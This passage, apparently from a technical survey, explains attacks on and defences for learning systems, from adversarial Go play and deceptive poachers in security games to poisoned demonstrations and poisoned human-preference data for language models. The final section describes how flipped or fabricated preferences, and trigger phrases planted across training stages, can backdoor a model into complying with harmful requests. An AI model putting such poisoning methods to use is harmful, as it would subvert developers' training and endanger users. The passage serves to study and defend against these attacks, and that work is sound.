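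KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after further training against the new version, the attacker used a slight variation of the same trick to win 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again and tried two more. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defence.

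| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some form of ring. Another attacker exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version by tricking it into giving away two stones at a bad moment. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 positions per move, after using only 6% as much computation as KataGo's training.

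The defences still made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of the experiments, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. After the nine rounds, a new attacker won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took much less computation than finding a new one. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. The researchers suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, or if it kept learning while attackers searched for its weaknesses.

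More recent tests of false observations have had mixed results. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight defences on three simulated robots. For each combination of defence and robot, they trained 2,328 attackers with different settings against the finished policy. The table shows some of the results.

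| Defence | Robot | Reward without attack | Reward under worst attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour actions with a good estimated worst case | HalfCheetah | 5,666 | −89 |
| The same, plus a penalty if small changes in observation alter the actions | HalfCheetah | 4,786 | 4,397 |
| The penalty alone | Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 |
| The penalty, with its weight adjusted during training | Walker2d | 5,763 | 3,866 |

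Some defences kept most of their reward against thousands of new attackers, while others collapsed. On a third robot, Hopper, even the best defence's reward fell from 2,617 to 1,487. These figures may overstate how well the defences work, because Andam and colleagues reported each method's best-performing trained agent under attack. They measured only reward, not safety.

### The price of caution

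Planning for the worst can sacrifice a lot of reward to protect against an opponent who never appears. The drone trained by Liu and colleagues lost half its reward in the Circle task even when nobody attacked. The problem gets worse as the plan has to cover more possible opponents. If the warehouse robot also had to plan for someone who could wreck it in either corridor, its best policy might be to stay at the dock. Some researchers in security games therefore minimise the largest possible regret instead, which gives less weight to situations where every policy does badly.

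Liu and colleagues reply that reward and safety are not interchangeable. A car crash is much worse than a late arrival. Judging a defence only by its performance without an attack is also misleading. Under the reward-maximising attack, the ordinary drone's reward in the Circle task fell from 707 to 122, while the defended drone earned 364.

Designers can also adjust how cautious a learner is. Liu and colleagues begin training with small false shifts and gradually increase them, so that the agent doesn't become too cautious to explore. Andam and colleagues let the designer choose what share of its normal reward the policy may lose under attack. A lower tolerance didn't always make the policy more robust. With one method on HalfCheetah, the policy earned a reward of 4,680 under one type of attack when the tolerance was 20%, but only 888 when it was 10%.

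## Treating the opponent as a player with aims of its own

The fifth view is that real attackers have goals, and that a defender who knows those goals can do better than one who assumes the worst. A worst-case plan may devote protection to attacks that nobody wants to make.

This example is adapted from *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019). A warehouse has two doors and one guard. The defender loses 1 if a thief gets through an unguarded door and loses nothing otherwise. The thief gains 3 by getting through door A, 1 by getting through door B, and nothing if the guard is there.

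A defender who plans for the worst has the guard spend half the time at each door, and loses 0.5 per attempt on average whichever door the thief tries. A defender who knows the thief's preferences can keep the guard at A three quarters of the time and at B one quarter. The thief then expects to gain 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 at A and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 at B. If the guard spends slightly less time at A, the thief prefers A, and the defender loses just over 0.25 per attempt on average, about half as much as with the even split.

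In a security game, a type of Stackelberg game, the defender is the leader and commits to a random patrol of a few guards over many targets. The attacker is the follower and watches long enough to learn how often each target is guarded, but not where the guards will be on a given night. The attacker then strikes the target they expect to gain most from. Gan and colleagues note that Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service use scheduling systems built on these games. The survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes how researchers then turned to poaching and illegal fishing. Poachers strike far more often than terrorists and plan each attack less carefully, so they leave much more data to learn from.

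### Learning what the attacker wants

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can try different patrols and see where the attacker strikes. If the defender gradually increases the guard's time at door A, the thief switches from A to door B when the guard is at A 75% of the time. If the switch comes when the guard spends a share $c$ of the time at A, then A is worth $c/(1-c)$ times as much to the thief as B. Here, A is worth 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as much.

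The defender learns from the attacker's choices, so the attacker can poison the feedback without touching a sensor or a log. Suppose the thief switches to B as soon as the guard spends more than half the time at A. The defender concludes that both doors are worth the same to the thief and divides the guard's time evenly. The thief then goes through A and earns 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 instead of 0.75, while the defender loses 0.5 instead of 0.25. Verifying the feedback would not help, because every break-in really happened.

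### Two types of poacher

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, work through a similar case with rangers who can patrol only one of two conservation areas at a time. Black-market prices vary, so the poacher is equally likely to be type A, who gains a lot from area 1, or type B, who values both areas equally. The payoffs are:

| Rangers patrol | Poacher attacks | Rangers | Type A | Type B |
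|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the rangers should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. Type A then expects 0 from either area and attacks area 1, which gives the rangers 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. Against type B, they should divide their time evenly, which gives both sides 0. If poachers of both types behaved honestly, the rangers would average 0.25.

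But type A gains by imitating type B. The rangers then divide their time evenly, and type A attacks area 1 and earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1 instead of 0. The rangers can't tell the two types apart and earn 0 from both.

The remedy is to change how the rangers respond to a poacher who behaves like type B. They still divide their time almost evenly, but patrol area 1 very slightly more, so that a real type B prefers area 2. This lowers the rangers' payoff against type B from 0 to −0.005. To keep pretending, a type A must now attack area 2 as well, for an expected payoff of (1/3 − 1)/2 = −1/3. Behaving honestly gives him 0, so he stops pretending. The rangers' average payoff is 0.2475, almost as much as if nobody had a reason to lie. If they ignored the poacher's behaviour and chose the best single patrol for both types, their payoff would be 0.

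Such a remedy is hard to find when there are many types and actions. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the leader's best policy within a useful ratio in general Stackelberg games. Without deception, the problem is easy because the leader can plan for each type separately.

Deception can also benefit the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if neither does. A follower who betrays a cooperative leader gets 0 and leaves the leader with −3, so the leader refuses to cooperate. If the follower consistently behaves as if it prefers mutual cooperation, the leader can safely cooperate, and both get −1 instead of −2.

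### Why the defender may learn nothing

The thief who pretended that both doors were equally valuable was pretending to be in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In their paper on security games, Gan and colleagues prove that this choice follows a general rule. Whatever the attacker really wants, it is always optimal for it to mislead the defender into a maximin strategy, the plan with the best worst-case result.

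The argument has three steps:

1. The defender can guarantee an average of −0.5 by dividing the guard's time evenly, so no lie will make the defender choose a plan that seems worse than that.
2. The door the thief is expected to attack must therefore have a guard at least half the time. Otherwise the defender would expect to lose more than 0.5.
3. The maximin plan gives every door exactly this minimum. The thief can't get a lower level of protection at any door, so the best lie is one that leads to the maximin plan and leaves the thief free to attack the favourite door.

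The same reasoning applies to any number of targets. If the maximin plan leaves no target completely unprotected or completely safe, the attacker can get the defender to adopt it by imitating the zero-sum type. This is the plan that worst-case planning recommends, and the defender could have computed it without observing any attacks, so it has gained nothing from learning.

The proof assumes that the attacker keeps behaving like the false type after the defender has settled on a plan. It also ignores what both sides gain or lose during learning, on the grounds that the learning phase is short. An attacker that would lose a lot by lying during that phase might prefer to be honest.

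### Preparing a response to each claim

The defender can limit the damage by committing in advance to a policy that specifies a patrol for each type the attacker might appear to be. Suppose door B is worth 1 to the thief, and door A is worth either 3 or 1. If the thief seems to value the doors equally, the guard could spend 50% of the time at A, 49% at B and 1% at neither. A thief who really values them equally then attacks B. An impostor must also attack B to keep up the pretence, and gains 0.51 on average, less than the 0.75 from behaving honestly. Against a thief who really values the doors equally, this patrol raises the defender's average loss from 0.50 to 0.51.

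This works only if the defender has thought of every type. A thief who could also pretend that A was worth 1.1 times as much as B would face a guard at A about 52% of the time and could earn about 1.43.

To compare policies, Gan and colleagues first shift all payoffs so that none is negative. They divide what the defender earns under the policy by what the defender could have earned if the attacker had been honest, and take the lowest ratio across attacker types. The defender's worst payoff would be a poor measure, because no policy can beat maximin against an attacker who really is the zero-sum type.

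For a finite list of types, an efficient algorithm finds the policy with the highest ratio. It sorts the types from highest to lowest by the payoff the defender would get if that type were honest. For each type in turn, it chooses the lightest protection that gives the defender at least the required share of that payoff and keeps every earlier type from gaining by imitating this one. It repeats this for different shares until it finds the highest one that works. Under the resulting policy, every type does best by being honest.

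They also propose a rougher method for when the defender can't list the types. Whenever several targets are equally attractive to the type the attacker appears to be, the defender randomly chooses which to make slightly more attractive. An impostor then can't count on attacking its favourite target. For example, if the thief claims that both doors are equal, the defender leaves B slightly more exposed half the time, and the thief has to attack it. The average payoff from lying falls from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than 0.75, so the method makes lying less profitable but doesn't prevent it.

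In simulated games, ignoring deception made little difference when all the attacker types were random. When the attacker could also imitate a zero-sum type, a defender who ignored deception did much worse than one who used the best policy. The best policy sometimes did nearly as well as if the attacker had been honest.

### Computing the best lie

The attacker in the poacher example chooses from a short list of types. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the follower imitate any payoffs in any finite Stackelberg game.

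In one example, a leader and a follower effectively haggle over one unit of value. The leader chooses the probability of demanding the whole unit instead of conceding it, and the follower can accept or walk away. If the follower walks away, the leader gets nothing and the follower gets 0.1. An honest follower accepts as long as its expected share is at least 0.1, so the leader demands the unit 90% of the time and earns 0.9. If the follower instead behaves as if walking away were worth 0.99, the leader demands the unit only 1% of the time and earns 0.01, while the follower earns 0.99.

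The follower can't push the leader below the maximin value, which is 0 here, because the leader can always play its maximin strategy. If the leader sees only the follower's responses, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least that value. To do so, the follower responds as desired to one commitment and as harmfully as possible to all others, so that the leader prefers that commitment.

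Such responses might look suspicious, since they may not fit any fixed set of payoffs. But Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can efficiently compute false payoffs that lead to its best possible outcome. With an arbitrarily small sacrifice, it can also make the outcome it wants the leader's only optimal choice. The leader therefore can't treat consistent behaviour as evidence of honesty.

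### Responding slowly

A thief who lies earns less while the defender is still learning. Suppose the guard is at door A 60% of the time. An honest thief goes to A and earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. A thief who pretends that the doors are equal must go to B and earns only 0.6. The lying thief gives up 0.6 now but, if the lie convinces the defender, earns an extra 0.75 on every later attempt.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, use this cost to keep the attacker almost honest. They assume that the attacker discounts the future, so a payoff counts for a factor $\gamma < 1$ less with each round of delay. One reason to do so is that the attacker may not be around for long. If the defender waits $D$ rounds before reacting to anything the attacker does, a lie that convinces the defender at once is worth

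$$0.75\times\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a lie that takes effect in the next round is worth 6.75 to the thief, who loses only 0.6 by telling it. With a delay of 24 rounds, the lie is worth slightly less than 0.6, so the thief does better by being honest.

In general, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything that happens after $D$ rounds is worth at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ to the attacker. A delay of about

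$$T_\gamma\log\frac{T_\gamma}{\varepsilon},\qquad T_\gamma=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

reduces this to $\varepsilon$. The attacker then never gives up more than $\varepsilon$ in the present round, and lies only when two targets are almost equally attractive. The defender still needs a learner that tolerates these small errors, much like the learners that tolerate a limited amount of tampering.

### Learning from fewer attacks

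For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues designed such a learner, called Clinch. It uses the fact that the defender's best plan in these games also gives the attacker the lowest possible payoff. If the thief attacks A when the guard is there 60% of the time, A must be the thief's best option under that patrol. A plan that guards A less would let the thief earn more, so it can't be the best plan. Each attack therefore gives the defender a minimum level of protection for the attacked target.

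Clinch works as follows:

1. It keeps a minimum level of protection for each target and tries a patrol at the centre of the plans that satisfy all the minimums.
2. When the attacker strikes, it raises the minimum for that target to just below the level it tried. The small margin allows for lies about targets that are nearly equal.
3. It repeats this until it has almost minimised the attacker's payoff, and then removes any protection that turns out to be unnecessary.

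Each attack rules out a substantial share of the remaining plans. Earlier methods treated each target as a separate problem and needed on the order of $n^3$ observed attacks for $n$ targets. Clinch needs close to order $n$ to find a close approximation to the best plan, and order $n^2$ to find an exact solution under the earlier assumptions. With 100 targets, ignoring constants and logarithms, the earlier methods need a million attacks, while Clinch needs about a hundred for the approximation or 10,000 for the exact solution. No method can do much better than order $n$, because each attack reveals only which of the $n$ targets the attacker chose.

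To make use of the delay, one version of Clinch tries a new patrol for one round, then uses the best plan found so far until the attacker has little to gain from having lied. Its regret over $T$ rounds is of order $n(\log T + T_\gamma)$, up to further logarithms. If the defender doesn't know $\gamma$, another version runs copies of Clinch with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, and combines their results. Lykouris and colleagues handled an unknown amount of corruption in a similar way.

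### When the attacker is as patient as the defender

The guarantee weakens as the attacker becomes more patient. The table shows how long the defender must wait before the attacker no longer gains from the lie about the doors. It also shows the regret bound for 50 targets over a million rounds, ignoring constants and the other logarithmic factors.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Delay needed, in rounds | Regret bound |
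|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24 | 1,200 |
| 0.99 | 481 | 5,700 |
| 0.999 | 7,128 | 51,000 |
| 0.99995 | About 203,000 | More than a million, so no guarantee |

The defender in this theory weights all rounds equally. If the attacker does too, its discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 and no delay works. A thief who gives up 0.6 today and earns an extra 0.75 on each later round comes out ahead if even one round remains after the delay. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a criminal gang or a state that expects to operate for as long as the defender.

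A well-known result on pricing suggests that this problem is fundamental. It implies that a leader cannot learn effectively from a fully strategic follower, such as a buyer who keeps refusing fair prices to get a lower one. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) places no limits on the follower's strategy, but measures the leader's average payoff over the types of follower the leader might meet. By this measure, a leader who learns can do better than one who doesn't, and the benefit does not come only from the leader's power to commit. This is not a safety guarantee, because the average can be good even when the leader loses heavily against some types.

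Another option is to limit how much the follower can manipulate. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) considers a follower who knows the leader's learning rule and has a budget for distorting what the leader sees. For one class of games with quadratic costs, it proves a lower bound on the leader's regret and shows that a simple learning rule achieves regret of the same order if the follower is approximately rational. It also describes a case where the follower's manipulation partly corrects an error in the leader's estimates, reducing the leader's regret.

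### When the learner moves second

An agent that learns by trial and error can also be the follower. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies a leader who exploits a follower that uses UCB, the optimistic rule from the two-corridor example. Earlier attacks on UCB falsified its rewards, but this leader only makes legal moves, so every reward the follower receives is real.

The leader first plays a strategy that gives one of the follower's actions a high payoff, which raises that action's average in the follower's records. The leader then switches to a strategy under which the action gives the leader a high payoff but is no longer the follower's best choice. The follower keeps taking it because of the good early results. In games that meet three conditions, the leader gets a strictly higher total payoff than any fixed commitment could achieve against a follower who always responds optimally.

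A corruption budget that counts false readings would be zero here, because the leader falsifies nothing. The follower wrongly treats rewards as coming from a fixed source, when they depend on the leader's strategy.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Knowing what attackers want isn't enough if they don't always choose the best way to get it. With the guard at door A 75% of the time, the thief is indifferent between the doors. The standard theory assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender prefers, here A, and that the defender can ensure this with a tiny adjustment. But a thief who can't detect such a small difference may well go to B, where the defender loses 0.75. If the thief picks at random, the average loss is 0.5, no better than under worst-case planning.

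Researchers often model imperfect attackers with quantal response. An attacker who expects to earn $U_j$ from target $j$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ increases, the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best target. With $\lambda = 5$, the defender loses least by keeping the guard at A about 66% of the time. The thief then chooses A on roughly 86% of attempts, and the average loss is 0.39 instead of 0.5.

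Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, tested this approach on two simulated computer networks with real software vulnerabilities, where the defender placed decoys to trap intruders. Planning for an error-prone attacker earned the defender 46% to 175% more than the standard plan, even when the defender misjudged how rational the attacker was. In one network, the standard plan left nine targets equally attractive to the attacker, although attacks on some harmed the defender much more than attacks on others.

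The results support planning for an attacker's mistakes but do not address deception. A poacher may avoid an area by mistake or to mislead the rangers. The records may look the same in both cases, but only the deceptive poacher will return once the rangers have moved elsewhere.

### Learning while on patrol

Wildlife protection provides the most realistic tests of learning in this field. Rangers can't spend months only gathering data, because animals die in the meantime. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduces LIZARD, an algorithm that plans patrols both to find snares and to learn where poachers operate.

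LIZARD is an optimistic learner. It divides a park into cells of one square kilometre and estimates how many attacks rangers could detect in each cell with a given amount of effort. It also uses what rangers find in one cell to estimate the results in similar cells, such as those with the same forest cover, animal density and distance to a river. This narrows the range of plausible values, so LIZARD needs many fewer exploratory patrols.

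Old patrol records can make an optimistic learner perform worse at first. Suppose rangers have visited one good area hundreds of times and another area never. The learner is certain about the first and very uncertain about the second, so it keeps sending patrols to the second even if they find nothing. LIZARD avoids this by using the results of old patrols but ignoring how many there were when it calculates its uncertainty.

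Xu and colleagues built a simulator from real patrol records in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They gave each algorithm about two months of past data and let it plan 500 days of patrols. In the table, 0 is the result of a fixed plan based on the old data and 100 is the best possible result. The table compares their algorithm with CUCB, the next-best method, which learns about each cell separately.

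| Cells and ranger teams | LIZARD, day 200 | CUCB, day 200 | LIZARD, day 500 | CUCB, day 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cells, 1 team | 79.5 | 45.0 | 93.1 | 57.1 |
| 25 cells, 5 teams | 61.4 | 49.5 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| 100 cells, 5 teams | 74.7 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 50.9 |
| 100 cells, 10 teams | 56.8 | 35.5 | 71.9 | 49.4 |

LIZARD was ahead in every case, by 12 to 49 points on day 200 and by 2 to 36 points on day 500. But the simulated poachers did not react to the patrols. The chance of finding a snare in a cell depended only on the cell and the rangers' effort that day.

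### How real poachers respond to patrols

Real poachers seem to react to patrols. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) analysed seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, including 138,000 GPS points from patrols. More patrols in a cell reduced the likelihood of poaching there later. Each extra unit of patrol effort, on their normalised scale, lowered the odds of detecting illegal activity by about 15% from one month to the next. The likelihood of poaching increased after patrols in neighbouring cells, which suggests that some poachers had moved. The model allows for some cells being more attractive to poachers than others, but rangers following poachers into a neighbourhood could produce a similar pattern.

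The strength of these reactions is hard to estimate, so the researchers designed MIRROR, an algorithm that plans for a range of possible poachers. It minimises the largest regret, which is the most its plan could fall short of the best plan for any poacher in the range.

The two-door example shows how this differs from worst-case planning. Suppose the thief values A either three times as much as B or the same, and the defender can't find out which. Worst-case planning keeps the guard at A half the time and never loses more than 0.5 on average. But if the thief prefers A, the defender loses 0.5 and could have lost only 0.25, so the regret is 0.25. With the guard at A 62.5% of the time, the defender loses 0.375 if the thief prefers A and 0.625 if the thief values the doors equally. The regret is 0.125 in both cases, half the maximum under worst-case planning, but the largest average loss rises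 from 0.5 to 0.625.

MIRROR uses two RL learners that take turns searching, one for a better patrol policy and one for the poacher against whom the current policy has the most regret. In a simulator based on the Ugandan analysis, MIRROR had a lower maximum regret than all four alternatives, including one that planned for the worst case. Its advantage grew as the planning period lengthened. The comparison partly favours MIRROR, since the worst-case method wasn't designed to minimise regret.

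MIRROR doesn't update its range of possible poachers in response to new attacks, so a poacher can't mislead it by changing behaviour during the patrols. But someone has to set that range in advance, possibly from old records, and if those records are false, the real poacher could fall outside it.

### Evidence from simulations and the field

*Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2020) assumes the rangers start with no information about how poachers respond. Its algorithm, StackelUCB, uses past attacks to estimate where the poachers will go in response to each patrol, with a confidence interval. Against a single type of poacher, it chooses the patrol that would do best under the response in the interval most favorable to the rangers. Its regret is sublinear if the response function is fixed and smooth.

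In a simulated park with 25 cells, the algorithm from Sessa and colleagues found the best available patrol after about 60 rounds. It did better than a worst-case plan and a plan based on 1,000 earlier random observations. The theory also covers an adversary who changes the type of opponent from round to round, but it assumes that the learner sees the type after each round and that every type responds according to a fixed rule. The observed locations contain random errors that average to zero, but errors introduced by a deceptive poacher may not. Sessa and colleagues advise users to verify the data and add separate safety measures.

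The table summarises the tests of the three algorithms.

| Algorithm | Source of the poacher model | Test | Did poachers deceive the learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIZARD | Patrol records from Cambodia | Simulation | No |
| MIRROR | Patrol records from Uganda | Simulation | No |
| StackelUCB | Artificial model | Simulation | No |

Rangers have used patrol plans based on predictions of poaching, and the LIZARD paper cites successful field trials from 2020. Those trials tested predictions made from past data. The paper describes deploying LIZARD itself as the next step, so its results do not show how poachers would respond to an algorithm that learns from their behaviour.

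The paper also considers whether poachers could use LIZARD to predict where rangers will go, and concludes that they would need the patrol data, which they don't have. This protection is weaker than in a security game, where the defender's plan has to work even if the attacker has watched it. It also doesn't rule out deception, because poachers know where they put their own snares. They could leave cheap snares in a part of the park with few animals, where LIZARD would count each discovery as a success and send more patrols.

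## Poisoned demonstrations and human preferences

Most of the theorems so far concern an agent that receives numerical feedback after each action and stores what it learns in a table or a short list of features. Language models and many robots learn from human demonstrations and preferences, and store what they learn in large neural networks. If the theorems carry over to these systems, a designer who can bound the share of false data can also bound the damage. Otherwise, the designer needs verified data or a trustworthy test at the end of training.

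### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, the agent sees pairs of states and actions from an expert and tries to act as the expert would. It receives no rewards. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Behavioral cloning imitates false records as closely as true ones. Suppose an expert always turns right at each of 20 junctions, and an attacker changes 10% of the recorded turns at each junction to left. The cloned policy then turns left 10% of the time at each junction, so it completes the route without a mistake on only about 12% of trips. Collecting more recordings doesn't help if the same share of them is false.

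In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) replace the average in this formula with a median. They divide the pairs at random into small batches, compute the average loss in each batch, and judge policies by the median of these averages. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs is false, each batch may hold at most $1/(3\varepsilon)$ pairs. For example, if 100 of 1,000 pairs are false, each batch may hold at most three. The false pairs can then spoil at most 100 of the 333 batches, so the median still reflects the clean ones.

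The definition allows an attacker to change any fraction below half. But the rule for batch sizes works only for fractions up to a third, because a batch must contain at least one pair.

Some error remains however many demonstrations there are. With unlimited data and a perfect search for the best policy, the bound on lost reward is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The square in the denominator arises because one wrong action can take the agent to states that the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 1% of the pairs are false, the bound is 10, ignoring constants. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is the most the agent could lose anyway.

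The method did far better than this in tests on four simulated walking and running robots. With 60,000 pairs, up to 20% of them false, it nearly matched the expert, while ordinary cloning failed badly. When 15% of the pairs were false, ordinary cloning still failed after the number of pairs was increased from 5,000 to 80,000. However, Liu and colleagues chose the false pairs at random and gave them extreme or random actions, whereas an attacker would choose the states where a wrong action does the most harm.

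### Thin data is easy to falsify

Offline RL also learns from a fixed dataset, but the dataset includes rewards and need not come from an expert. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) work out what an attacker can achieve by concentrating on one part of the dataset. If a warehouse has 100 combinations of state and action, at least one combination accounts for no more than 1% of the data. An attacker who can falsify 0.5% of all records can falsify at least half of those for that combination, and one who can falsify 1% can falsify all of them.

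For a linear MDP with $d$ features and episodes of $H$ steps, it is proven that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of $dH\varepsilon$ when an attacker falsifies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records. A table with 100 state-action combinations has $d = 100$, so falsifying 0.1% of the records can remove about a tenth of the available reward, up to a constant factor. This bound holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and never sees the actual dataset. It also holds if the learner chose how to collect the data, as long as it made that choice without knowing the task.

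Most real records are worse than this, because people seldom try actions that they expect to be bad. Two later results show how thin coverage increases the damage:

- Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, prove a bound in which tampering adds an error proportional to the total corruption, divided by the number of episodes and by a coefficient for how well the data cover the task. Their method has to know the amount of corruption.
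- *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds of the same form for a learner that builds a model of its environment. The two differ mainly by a factor of the episode length.

With 100 units of corruption in 100,000 recorded episodes, reducing the coverage coefficient from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the lower bound from 0.01 to 1.

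When the data include few examples of an action, a learner also needs to know how much tampering occurred. Suppose a warehouse has records of 10,000 old deliveries. The robot used the narrow corridor for 500 of them and succeeded 450 times, and it succeeded on half of its deliveries through the wide corridor. If the records are genuine, the narrow corridor is much better. But an attacker who can alter 4% of the records could have changed 400 failures in the narrow corridor into successes, in which case its true success rate is 10%. A learner that chooses the narrow corridor loses an average of 0.4 successes per trip if the records were altered this way, and one that chooses the wide corridor loses the same amount if they are genuine.

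Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, no offline method can do well on both clean and corrupted data unless it knows which it has. Some of the exploring learners described earlier did not need to know this. An exploring robot can make 5,000 more trips through the narrow corridor, and the attacker would have to falsify those as well. A learner restricted to old records avoids the dangers of exploration, but it cannot check those records by collecting new data.

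### Why a preference acts less directly than a reward

Developers of language models often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and say which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $r$ that predicts these choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response A to response B with probability

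$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The language model then learns by RL to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It trains the language model to raise the probability of preferred responses compared with rejected ones, with both probabilities measured relative to the reference model.

A false reward can be any size unless something limits it, but flipping a preference only swaps the winner and the loser. If eight out of ten people prefer A to B, A's fitted score is 1.39 higher than B's. Flipping three of those eight judgements makes the scores equal, and no single flip has more effect than any other. The effect on other responses depends on how the network fits all the comparisons together.

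*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) calculates the effect of flipping comparisons for DPO with log-linear policies, which choose responses according to a weighted sum of fixed features. Training stops when the gradients from all the comparisons and the penalty sum to zero. Flipping a comparison adds a fixed vector to this sum. The vector's direction is given by the difference in features between the two responses, and its size doesn't depend on how far training has gone. An attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to the one that would make the sum zero at the target policy.

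An exact attack therefore requires at least $g/(2\beta)$ flips, where $g$ is the size of the required push and $\beta$ is the strength of DPO's penalty for leaving the reference model. It may require many more, because the attacker can flip only comparisons that are already in the dataset. Suppose each flip gives a push of 1 and the attacker needs a push of 50. Then 50 flips are enough if all the pushes point the same way, but if they point in unrelated directions, $K$ flips produce a combined push of only $\sqrt K$, so the attacker needs at least 2,500. The attack is impossible if no comparison differs in the required direction.

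Yang and colleagues tested whether their methods could find such flips. They chose a set of flips in advance, so a successful attack always existed, and the experiments do not measure how often a harmful target can be reached. On 50 real comparisons with seven hidden flips, both methods found all seven. The resulting policy differed from the clean one by about 0.224 and from the target by 0.012.

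A flipped comparison gives a fixed push in a log-linear policy. In a neural network, the push generally changes during training, so an attacker can't simply add up the effects in advance. But the minimum number of flips for a log-linear policy doesn't carry over to a neural network.

### How many false preferences are enough

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds fabricated comparisons instead of flipping existing ones. The attacker knows the environment and the learning method, and can construct a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. For both RLHF and DPO, the number of fabricated comparisons that is enough to guarantee that the attack succeeds grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset, all else equal.

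Yang and colleagues interpret this as showing that the attacker needs that many. The theorems don't establish this, because they give an upper limit on the size of the best attack. For DPO there is also a lower limit. Ignoring the attacker's tolerance for error, it is about

$$\frac{\lambda D^2}{0.28} - n$$

where $D$ is the distance between the target and reference policies in parameter space, $\lambda$ is the strength of a further penalty for distance from the reference, and $n$ is the number of clean comparisons. With $\lambda = 1$ and $D = 10$, an attacker facing an empty dataset needs about 360 comparisons. Once there are 360 clean comparisons, the limit falls to zero and rules out nothing. Preference datasets for language models are usually far larger than that, so these theorems leave open whether a handful of fabrications could be enough.

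Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy. Their comparison relies on the same lower limit, so it is also uninformative when the clean dataset is large.

### Poison at two stages

Experiments on real language models came before this theory. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by poisoning the preference data, so that a trigger phrase made the model comply with harmful requests.

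Training usually has several stages, with data from different suppliers. The model first imitates good responses in supervised fine-tuning, then learns from preferences. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (June 2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues compared poisoning both stages with poisoning only one, using four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Of the 24,500 fine-tuning examples, 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They falsified a small share of these refusals and later flipped a small share of the preferences, using the same trigger in both stages.

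The table shows how often the smallest model gave harmful answers to requests containing the trigger after DPO.

| False refusal examples | Flipped preferences | Harmful answers |
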